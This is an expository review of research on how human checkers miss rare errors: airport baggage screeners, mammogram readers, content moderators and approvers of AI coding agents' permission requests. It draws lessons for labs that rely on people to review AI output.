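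*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. First, they may give up sooner. Peltier and Becker's students took 6.5 seconds to decide that a display had no target when targets were common, but only 4.9 seconds when they were rare. Second, people may need more evidence before they flag an item, so they look at a weapon but don't flag it. Third, their attention may be guided less well. People tend to look at gun-like shapes first if they have recently seen several guns, but may not if they haven't seen one for weeks.

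Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer, showing them half of the display at a time, and using an eye tracker to tell them which areas they had not yet looked at. Another group eliminated the effect by having people pick the item in each display that most resembled a target. At an airport, screeners would have to pick an item from every bag, even the harmless ones. The effect returned when other researchers added a second question, about whether the chosen item really was a target.

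Knowing which targets matter most may help people find rare ones. In the experiment by Nakashima and colleagues, ten radiologists missed 4.3% of the harmless lesions, which appeared in 40% of the scans, but only 1.5% of the cancers, which appeared in 2%. However, the task was unlike ordinary screening because it was easy and half of the scans contained a lesion. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. Even then, how often a target appeared affected their performance more than its reward did.

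### Threat image projection

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection (TIP), software that merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener clears or rejects the bag as usual, then gets a message that the threat was fictional. The software records the response and calculates the share of planted threats the screener catches. Becker and colleagues describe a monthly check on this score, with remedial training for anyone below the required standard. Under European rules, many airports also make these screeners pass an image test before they go back to work.

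Threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get and makes threats less rare. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners reported that the work had become more engaging. But TIP performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily tell which settings work best.

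The score is a hit rate, which doesn't include false alarms, so a screener could raise it by rejecting more bags. It is also noisy. If a screener who really catches 88% of planted threats is shown 30 a month, chance alone would push the score below 82% or above 94% in about one month out of four. Hardmeier and colleagues consider TIP data reliable only if the airport has a large library of realistic images and combines several months of results.

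Some TIP images also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object or float at a strange angle, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of the images of bags. They knew that every image contained a fake and were looking for flaws, so they may have noticed more than they would at work. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that TIP still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images seemed realistic.

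Still, a screener who learned to recognise bad projections could get a high score without getting better at finding real weapons. The average hit rate at that airport was 88%, but Peltier and Becker cite a news report of undercover tests at US airports with a miss rate of 95%. The figures come from different countries, and screeners can fail an undercover test for reasons other than misreading an image. But the gap is large enough that an airport shouldn't treat a high TIP score as proof that its screeners would catch a real attacker.

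### Do planted targets help people find real ones?

In an earlier experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. They occasionally got a burst of 40 bags in which half had a target, with feedback after each. With these bursts, people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

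Becker and colleagues tried scattering the planted targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student did this once without extra displays and once with 50 extra ones that gave feedback. Some students got the extra displays in one burst, with a T in half of them, while the others got them scattered through the search, with a T in every one. Both methods raised the catch rate by about the same amount, and false alarms remained very rare.

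The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to other targets. The researchers had 160 students look for either a T or an O, and varied which of the two they planted. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding real Ts but not real Os, and the reverse was true when every planted target was an O. When the researchers planted both letters, students got better at finding both. The benefit for each letter generally grew with its share of the planted targets.

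In their third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students while planting one letter four times as often as the other. The catch rate rose from 68% to 76%. Students failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the displays that had one, down from 17.8%, but how often they looked at a target without recognising it did not reliably change. They also did not inspect more items before giving up. Early in each search, they looked more at items that resembled the more frequently planted letter. These results support the idea that planted targets work mainly by guiding attention, which would explain why the benefit is so specific.

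The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether feedback was necessary. The catch rate for the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. It rose even among students who got no feedback, so seeing the target more often seems to be enough. Students who got feedback did better overall (75% compared with 68%), but their lead didn't reliably differ between blocks with and without planted targets. Only the blocks with planted targets had feedback, so part of the lead may be a difference between the two groups. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because it makes sure that people see the planted targets they missed.

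Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared planted targets with double reading. In one condition, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. Reviewers then checked whatever the searcher had flagged. With letters as targets, the planted images probably raised the catch rate, but the evidence that they improved sensitivity (d′) was weak. With blurred discs that imitated tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

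The experiment was small, with only seven pairs of searchers in each version, and double reading was a demanding comparison. But it shows a risk that searchers who become readier to flag things will raise many false alarms when harmless items look like targets. Becker's letter experiments could hardly reveal this risk, because students almost never mistook an L for a T and so could become readier to flag things without raising many false alarms.

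### Planting errors in AI output

If Becker's results carry over to text, a lab that plants errors in its reviewers' work would have to include every kind of error it wants them to catch. Reviewers who kept finding invented citations would probably look harder at citations, but might be no better at noticing a missing safety warning. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, would help people find everything in that category. Planted errors may not protect against kinds of error that the lab hasn't thought of.

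Making errors noticeably more common also requires many planted errors. If 10 of 1,000 outputs contain a real error, the lab would need to add 100 outputs with planted errors to raise the prevalence from 1% to 10%. It would need far fewer to measure reviewers' performance. In either case, it should record how often reviewers flag correct outputs.

Planted errors should be ones the model could plausibly make. If someone changes a number so that it contradicts the rest of the paragraph, reviewers may learn to look for clumsy edits, much as screeners can learn to spot a floating gun. Real mistakes from earlier outputs would probably work better. The lab doesn't have to keep the practice secret, since Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets and the catch rate still seemed to rise. But it needs software that removes each planted error after the reviewer's verdict, so that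 missed errors don't reach users.

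## Fatigue and time on task

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped forward two positions instead of one. After about half an hour they began to miss more of these double jumps, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

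*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites rules that require breaks every 10 to 15 minutes for people who check cervical samples in England, and every 20 to 30 minutes for European baggage screeners. For mammograms, European guidelines from 2006 put the limit of good performance at 30 to 40 minutes. But *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) notes that such advice comes mainly from expert opinion.

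Researchers have never agreed about what declines during a watch. In the early 1960s, one pair of experimenters found that observers' criterion became stricter, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a signal. Another pair found that observers' ability to tell signals from non-signals (d′) fell. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent later concluded that d′ falls when events come quickly, and that only the criterion shifts when brief signals come slowly. He expected no loss of detections when the signal stays in view. A 1995 meta-analysis found that d′ fell in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, which challenged his conclusions. Klein and Feltmate question that result because false alarms are so rare in many of these experiments that d′ is hard to estimate. Also, an observer who looks away for a while flags nothing, which lowers both the catch rate and the false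 alarm rate and is easily mistaken for a change in judgement.

### A million mammograms

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for a vigilance decrement in a year of ordinary breast screening at 46 English centres, where 360 readers examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Software recorded the time of every decision, and the researchers counted any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break. They tracked the next 200 cases after each break, which took about two hours at the median of 36 seconds per case.

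The researchers found no reliable fall in the number of cancers that readers caught, or in the share caught when counting interval cancers from the following three years. The proportion of women recalled fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case, and most of the difference was in false alarms. The average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.

The data came from a trial that can answer the objection that women at the start of a list might differ from those at the end. In the trial, described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), two people read each batch of mammograms, and software randomly decided whether each of them would start with the first appointment or the last. The researchers expected pairs who read in opposite directions to tire on different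 women and so catch more cancers between them. These pairs did not catch more, which is itself evidence against a large decline in performance within a batch, though the median batch had only 35 women.

The random order also separates the effect of position in the session from differences between the women. If women with early appointments looked more suspicious, recalls would fall over a session for people who read forwards and rise for people who read backwards, but they fell for both groups. This check covers only the first 60 positions. The researchers also compared sessions of similar length, in case fast readers with low recall rates worked longest, and saw the same pattern.

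Neither check accounts for readers choosing when to stop. A reader who feels tired after 50 cases can take a break, so the sessions that reached 200 cases may be those in which the reader still felt fresh. The results support letting readers work for as long as they like, but not requiring them to read 200 cases in a row.

### Why this looks like a shift in criterion

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers didn't become better at recognising cancer over a session. The readers' d′, which measures how well they distinguish cancer from normal tissue, stayed about the same, while their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before flagging a case, rose. The researchers explain this with a model of the low-prevalence effect in which readers gradually end their searches sooner and require more evidence to flag anything. A long run of normal mammograms could plausibly produce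 both changes.

A stricter criterion for recall should make readers miss some cancers. The researchers suggest that English readers recall women so readily at the start that the first ones they stop recalling have only minimal signs. They also suggest that experts see so much at first glance that a shorter search does little harm.

Breaks seem to reset readers' criterion for recalling women. After a break of at least eight hours, readers initially recalled about 5% of them, compared with 4.7% after any break of 20 minutes or more. So a compulsory mid-session break would probably produce more false alarms, with no sign in these data that it would catch more cancers.

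But the data don't rule out a loss. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Two hundred cases contain 40 such steps, and

0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92

so the best estimate is a fall of about 8% over a full session, and the interval runs from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%.

Backmann and colleagues did find a loss in a Norwegian study of 2.9 million mammogram readings, made by 148 radiologists and covering 610,104 women. They counted any score above normal as a flag, although in Norway such a score leads only to a discussion.

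| | England, start to 200th case | Norway, 10th to 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | No reliable change (estimate −8%) | 4.0 → 3.6 per 1,000 readings (−10%) |
| Flags | All recalls: 4.66% → 3.24% | False flags: 5.4% → 3.9% |
| Time per case | Mean 73.7 → 55.1 seconds | Median 35 → 23 seconds (by the 150th case) |

The two studies therefore disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian figures also fit a shift in criterion, in which radiologists become less willing to flag a scan but no worse at telling cancers from healthy scans. Their catch rate fell from 88.6% to 84.8% and their false alarm rate from 5.2% to 3.8%. Their ability to discriminate (d′) was therefore 2.8 at both points, while their criterion (c) rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. For each additional cancer they missed, they raised nearly 40 fewer false alarms.

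The Norwegian loss may be partly an artefact. Radiologists found nearly twice as many cancers per reading in the first three cases of a batch as after the 66th, probably because colleagues had sometimes told them about suspicious cases, which they then read first. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of their main analysis, but any cancers moved to the front would still be missing from the rest of the batch. The study also had no data on interval cancers, so a cancer that both radiologists missed wasn't counted as a miss.

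### Why laboratories find larger losses

The results of laboratory sessions vary widely. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments in which radiology staff read sets of images with many abnormalities. The catch rate fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans. Over 60 bone X-rays it hardly changed, but readers correctly cleared more of the healthy cases. Performance did not decline in the two shorter mammogram sets, and in sessions of 27 cases the catch rate rose by 15 points.

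The CT experiment, where the scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, had the largest loss. That fits Broadbent's view that people lose detections over time mainly when the signal disappears before they have finished looking. A mammogram stays in view. One comparison can't confirm his view, though, because the experiments also differed in image type and session length.

Field studies outside medicine are few and small. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe one at an airport, where some baggage screeners worked the usual 20 minutes and others chose when to stop, up to an hour. The two groups caught a similar share of planted threats, and screeners felt more engaged when they could choose when to stop. Another study mixed simulated aircraft into live air traffic data and found no decline in performance over time among 16 radar operators. A brief wartime report found a decline among radar operators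 after 30 to 45 minutes, but gave few details of its methods.

Expertise and real stakes may help too. The English readers each had to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and they knew that a miss could harm someone. Volunteers who watch a clock hand lack both the practice and the responsibility. No study has varied pace, breaks, expertise and stakes separately in the same task, so we don't know how much each contributes. A reviewer of AI output who can set their own pace has at least one of these protections.

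### Tiredness from other causes

A reviewer can already be tired when a session starts. Sleep loss is the most clearly measured cause, using a test in which people press a button as soon as a timer appears. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects of partial or total sleep loss on this test, even in a three-minute version. But the test measures reaction speed, which matters little to someone checking a document at their own pace, so it is risky to use the results to estimate how many errors a tired reviewer misses.

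Backmann and colleagues cite their own earlier study of Norwegian screening, in which radiologists' catch rate fell over the day and they cleared more of the healthy women. This again looks like a stricter criterion, although it is hard to separate the hour of the day from the number of hours already worked in such records. Their later study adjusted for time of day and still found the change within batches.

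Workload seems to alter the effect of time on task. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 baggage screeners whose performance showed little sign of declining over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but did decline when bags arrived quickly. A reviewer with a long queue may feel unable to slow down, even if they are free to set the pace.

The evidence on boredom is much weaker. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026), Patrick Hall of George Washington University argues that people who check a system every day and find nothing wrong will stop paying attention. The claim is plausible, but the article offers no measurements. It is also hard to test, because when errors are rare, the work is boring and reviewers are also subject to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when there are few to find.

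### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. A user may see dozens of these requests a day, nearly all harmless. The best evidence on how this repetition affects users comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

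Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the request. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is far steeper than any in the mammography studies, and even the early rate is very low. Each request interrupted a coding task the testers had to finish, and they had less at stake than someone working on their own files.

The drop in the catch rate with repetition is less certain than the low overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests before seeing it may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. It also published the result to promote a feature that replaces most of these requests, and gave no false alarm rate for the testers.

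In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness if nearly every command is safe. The 39% rejection rate for the same agent's plans is more informative, because it shows that users can push back. However, they may reject a plan because they want something different, even if they haven't found an error.

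Users' own accounts suggest that habit weakens review. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some had done so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. These reports don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people don't file a report when nothing goes wrong.

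Reviewers also approve more AI-written code as the months pass. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

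Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers didn't measure code quality, so we can't tell whether reviewers were missing more errors.

We also don't know whether the reviewers read faster. The median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests treating a drop in review time with no change in approvals as a possible sign of failing attention. The English mammogram readers became 25% faster over a session with no reliable drop in the cancers they detected, so speed alone is a poor warning sign. A lab would need to plant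 errors to tell whether a faster reviewer is practised or inattentive.

### Annotators

No published study seems to track annotators' catch rate through a long session of labeling data or comparing chatbot answers, as the mammography studies do for mammogram readers. Like mammogram readers, annotators can usually keep an item on the screen until they decide. But they may have less expertise, less control over their breaks and less reason to care about any single item, so the reassuring English result may not apply to them.

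A lab could find out fairly cheaply by copying the English trial: give two annotators the same batch in opposite orders, with gold items scattered through it, and compare the catch rate and false alarm rate early and late in the session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the lab would need about 290 gold items containing mistakes near the start of sessions and 290 near the end, pooled across annotators. It would need somewhat more if annotators differ a lot in how they tire.

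## Content moderators: audits, written policies and agreement

Content moderators check posts, videos and adverts against a platform's written rules, and their employers score them with audits and gold items (cases with an established answer). Checking a chatbot's answers is more like moderation than like reading X-rays, because much of moderation involves language and a written policy. But the right answer is harder to establish in moderation than in reading X-rays or screening bags. A biopsy can show whether a shadow was cancer, and a hand search can show whether a bag held a knife, but nothing outside the policy can settle whether a joke counts as hateful conduct.

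### How platforms score a moderator

TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the field's professional association, describes two main methods. In quality sampling, a colleague or a dedicated quality team rechecks a sample of a moderator's decisions. In reverse quality sampling, the platform puts cases it has already judged, called gold items, back into the normal queue, much as airports plant fake threats. Platforms can use gold items to test for particular mistakes, but the items have to look exactly like ordinary cases, and old ones may not resemble what people are posting now.

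Many teams also hold calibration meetings, where moderators and auditors discuss disputed cases and agree on how the policy applies. The company then sets a target for the share of moderators' decisions that auditors confirm. According to Vice, some contractors who moderated Facebook said they could be fired if their "accuracy rate" was too low.

Small samples make such a target risky. If a moderator is right 95% of the time and an auditor checks 50 of their decisions a week, the score will be 92% or lower in about one week out of four by chance alone.

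The auditor can also be wrong. Suppose the moderator and the auditor each make the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

So the moderator scores 90.5%. Someone who never made a mistake would score only 95%, while someone who copied all the auditor's mistakes would score 100%. A moderator who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to learn the auditor's habits, even bad ones. Moderators also contest their scores, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) reports that these disputes with quality-control reviewers take time and attention and make the atmosphere worse.

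Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that the people who check its samples make mistakes. Sometimes two people label an item and a third breaks ties, which helps unless they all misread the policy in the same way. The page also contains an error of meaning, the kind that Shafto's proofreaders usually missed. It says that at a precision of 98% to 99%, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items "were incorrectly identified as violating", when it should say "correctly".

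According to TSPA's guide, a moderator who follows a rule perfectly will still make bad decisions if the rule is too simple, too vague or too rigidly enforced. The pattern of mistakes can help identify the cause. If one office keeps making the same mistake, its staff may have missed a training update. If moderators and auditors everywhere agree on a decision that seems absurd to outsiders, the platform should probably review the rule.

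### What platforms disclose under Article 42

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, the moderators' qualifications and language skills, and the training and support they get. Platforms must also report "indicators of accuracy", but only for automated moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) says that platforms "may" add figures on the accuracy of human reviewers, but does not require them to.

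*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first independent audits and found that almost half of the very large platforms fell short of these requirements. X declined to discuss its moderators' qualifications and language skills live with the auditors, and Booking.com didn't disclose its moderators' qualifications.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says that reviewers get extensive initial training, then regular training and tests. Those who handle allegedly illegal content get several weeks of training, with special instruction for subjects such as defamation. The report doesn't give test results or an accuracy figure for human reviewers, so readers can't tell whether the training works.

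The report shows that Meta had few or no reviewers for some languages. For Facebook and Instagram together, it had 635 reviewers for German, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Latvia has about 370,000 Facebook users per Latvian-language reviewer, compared with about 58,000 per German-language reviewer in Germany and Austria together. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content such as nudity, which it says doesn't require language skills to review. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish and only six for Estonian.

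*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the accuracy figures that platforms published for their moderation software in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100%, a precision (the share of flagged items that really broke a rule) of 96%, and a recall (the share of violations that the software caught) of 52%. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but a recall of 0.15%, so low that it may reflect an odd method of calculation. When few posts break the rules, software can miss most violations and still be almost perfectly accurate. Any published accuracy figure for human moderators would need to be checked for the same problem.

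### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals reveal mistakes with little extra work, since a platform has to judge the case again anyway. But they are a biased sample, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more readily than others. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reports that in one quarter of late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more content, but given that bias, it doesn't show how much.

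The table covers posts and other ordinary content that Facebook removed in the EU between January and June 2025. The figures are calculated from Meta's report and are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals.

| Rule | Removals made automatically | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded | Restored after complaint, per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94% | 2.5 |
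| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% | 4.0 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% | 2.8 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% | 2.5 |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35% | 3.3 |

Meta restored the same share of removed content under its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules, although 94% of complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. Treating the success rate of complaints as an error rate would imply that nearly all cybersecurity removals were wrong.

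Human reviewers make most of the removals for bullying and violence, and complaints about those removals seldom succeed. This may be because people are more accurate than software, but there are other possible explanations. People who post abuse may complain even when they clearly broke the rule, and a second reviewer who applies the same vague policy may repeat the first one's mistake.

Differences between languages make the figures even harder to interpret. Facebook later restored 23.1% of the Italian content that its software had acted on, but only 6.3% of the Irish content. Meta has 343 reviewers for Italian and none for Irish. The software is unlikely to be better at Irish, so the lower rate may mean that Irish speakers complain less or that Meta has nobody who can recognise the mistakes.

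Appeals also reveal some missed violations. When Facebook left up ordinary posts that people had reported, those people filed 1.94 million complaints, and Meta then removed about 190,000 items. These numbers exclude violations that nobody reported. Independent dispute bodies reversed 295 of the 491 Facebook decisions they ruled on, but those cases were an even more selective group, and the bodies may have interpreted the rules differently from Meta.

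Random audits would be much better evidence. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that outside experts found the company's accuracy audits well designed, "if executed as described". According to Davy, the experts also urged Facebook to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions, and not to rely on appeals alone.

### Do written rules make moderators better?

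Detailed rules can make people far more consistent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinion, another got a short definition of hate speech, and the third got detailed guidelines.

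| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The short definition made no useful difference, and people who received it seem to have relied on their own opinions instead. A company that gives its reviewers a one-paragraph definition of "harmful" can expect the same result.

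The experiment by Röttger and colleagues measured agreement rather than accuracy, and people who faithfully apply the same bad rule will also agree. The researchers recommend clear instructions with explanations and examples, but they didn't test examples separately from rules, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the guidelines helped. They also didn't test how well people cope with a very long policy. They cite Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which ran to 300 pages when they leaked in 2021, and warn that annotators need training and enough time to look things up.

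When detailed rules are in place, disagreement between moderators is useful because it shows that someone has misapplied a rule and needs more training, or that the rule doesn't cover the case and needs improving. This is the best argument for calibration meetings, which can turn a disputed case into a new worked example.

Discussion can also lead a group to the wrong answer, as it did when Norwegian radiologists dismissed some women who turned out to have cancer. In a calibration meeting, moderators may defer to the auditor who sets their scores. Having everyone record a verdict before the discussion would help. The platform could then test moderators on new gold items, because agreement on the cases they have just discussed is weak evidence that they learned anything.

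Moderators need knowledge of language and culture as well as written rules. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Targeted instructions reduced this kind of bias but didn't eliminate it. The EU counts a moderator as competent in a language at level B2, roughly upper intermediate, which may not be enough to recognise irony or a new slur. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* finds that smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language, and that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic get far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. These figures show where language knowledge is scarce, but they don't measure how many errors result.

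### Distressing content and time targets

For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that reviewed Facebook posts in Phoenix. According to Vice's summary of the article, some had anxiety and panic attacks, some said the content had radicalised them, and moderators got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says repeated exposure to the content they review leaves many moderators emotionally debilitated, and chaotic outsourced workplaces interfere with their decisions.

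This is reason enough to protect moderators, but interviews can't measure how distress changes their error rate. Someone who looks away from a violent video may miss a detail that matters, which would lower their ability to tell violations from acceptable content (d′). Distress could also change their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before removing something. Someone who has become numb may need more, while a frightened person may need less.

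A platform could measure this without exposing anyone to additional distressing material. It already decides who reviews what and when, so it could randomise the order of that work and place harmless-looking gold items after both graphic and ordinary batches. Comparing catch rates and false alarm rates would show whether and how performance suffers after graphic batches.

Time targets need the same kind of test. Facebook (2018) said that its reviewers were focused on "accuracy, not quotas", but that is a policy statement, not a measurement. Time pressure may do more damage in moderation than it did when baggage screeners faced a fast stream of bags, because moderators in a hurry can skip the guidelines and decide by instinct. Röttger's experiment suggests that they would then agree with each other much less.

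### Professional moderators against AI models

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with AI models on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to identify content that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and material for children. F1 in the table combines precision and catch rate into one score.

| Reviewer | Precision | Catch rate | F1 | Cost |
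|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash caught as many of the risky videos as the professionals did, at about a seventeenth of the cost, but it raised more false alarms. Its precision and catch rate imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the acceptable videos, compared with about 2% for the professionals. The effect of this difference looks small in the test because more than half of the videos belonged to a risky category. If only 5% did, about four in five of the model's flags would be wrong, compared with about one in three of the professionals'.

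The comparison favours people, however. The study scored the models against the professionals' own labels, while a senior colleague scored the professionals by checking a sample of their reviews. In a doubtful case, a model that disagreed with the professional would usually be marked wrong. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a brand-safety company. The models they tested are now well out of date, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed.

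Every model labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, a mistake that a person who knew some Japanese would be unlikely to make. But every model recognised a fictional serial killer whom the human reviewer had missed. People and models that make different mistakes can catch more together if someone looks at the cases where they disagree.

### When only the hard cases are left

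Software already makes most moderation decisions. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. The 97.6% figure measures precision, so it excludes violations that the software missed. TikTok had earlier cut its EU moderators from 6,354 to 5,807, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). The remaining moderators get more of the cases that software can't settle. Meta, for example, has people review all non-duplicate reports of illegal content under the EU's notice procedure.

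Accuracy scores become misleading when software takes over the easy cases. A moderator who is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones will score 97.1% on 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones. If software takes over 800 of the easy cases, the score falls to 89.5%, though the moderator is just as skilled. A manager with a 95% target would wrongly conclude that the moderator is failing. The platform should score easy and hard cases separately, and compare people over time using gold items, which are cases with known correct answers, of known difficulty.

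Auditors are most likely to be wrong or to disagree on hard cases, so a single auditor's verdict is an unreliable standard for scoring moderators on them. The platform could have several people judge each of these cases independently and drop it from the scoring if they can't agree.

New moderators may suffer most from the change because they would see fewer clear examples of ordinary, acceptable content. In the lung-scan experiment described earlier, novices seemed to reduce their false alarms by learning what ordinary scans look like. A platform can make up for the missing examples by training new moderators on easy cases that software has already decided.

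People also need to check a random sample of the software's decisions, including decisions to leave content up. Otherwise nobody will notice the violations it passes with high confidence. Meta says it audits random samples of decisions by both its software and reviewers. It also trains the software on reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers consistently misread a rule, the software may learn the same mistake. Auditors with the same training could then mark those wrong decisions as correct.

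## Code reviewers: what to look for, in what order and how much at once

A program that charges customers the wrong price is wrong regardless of policy, while the definition of a hateful post varies by platform. Researchers can therefore plant a bug in code, ask programmers to review it, and count how many find it. They have used such experiments to test what to tell reviewers to look for and in what order to show them the material.

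In code review, a programmer shows a proposed change to a colleague before adding it to the program. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a bundle of edits to one or more files. The reviewer sees the old and new versions side by side, comments on particular lines, and approves the change or asks for more work.

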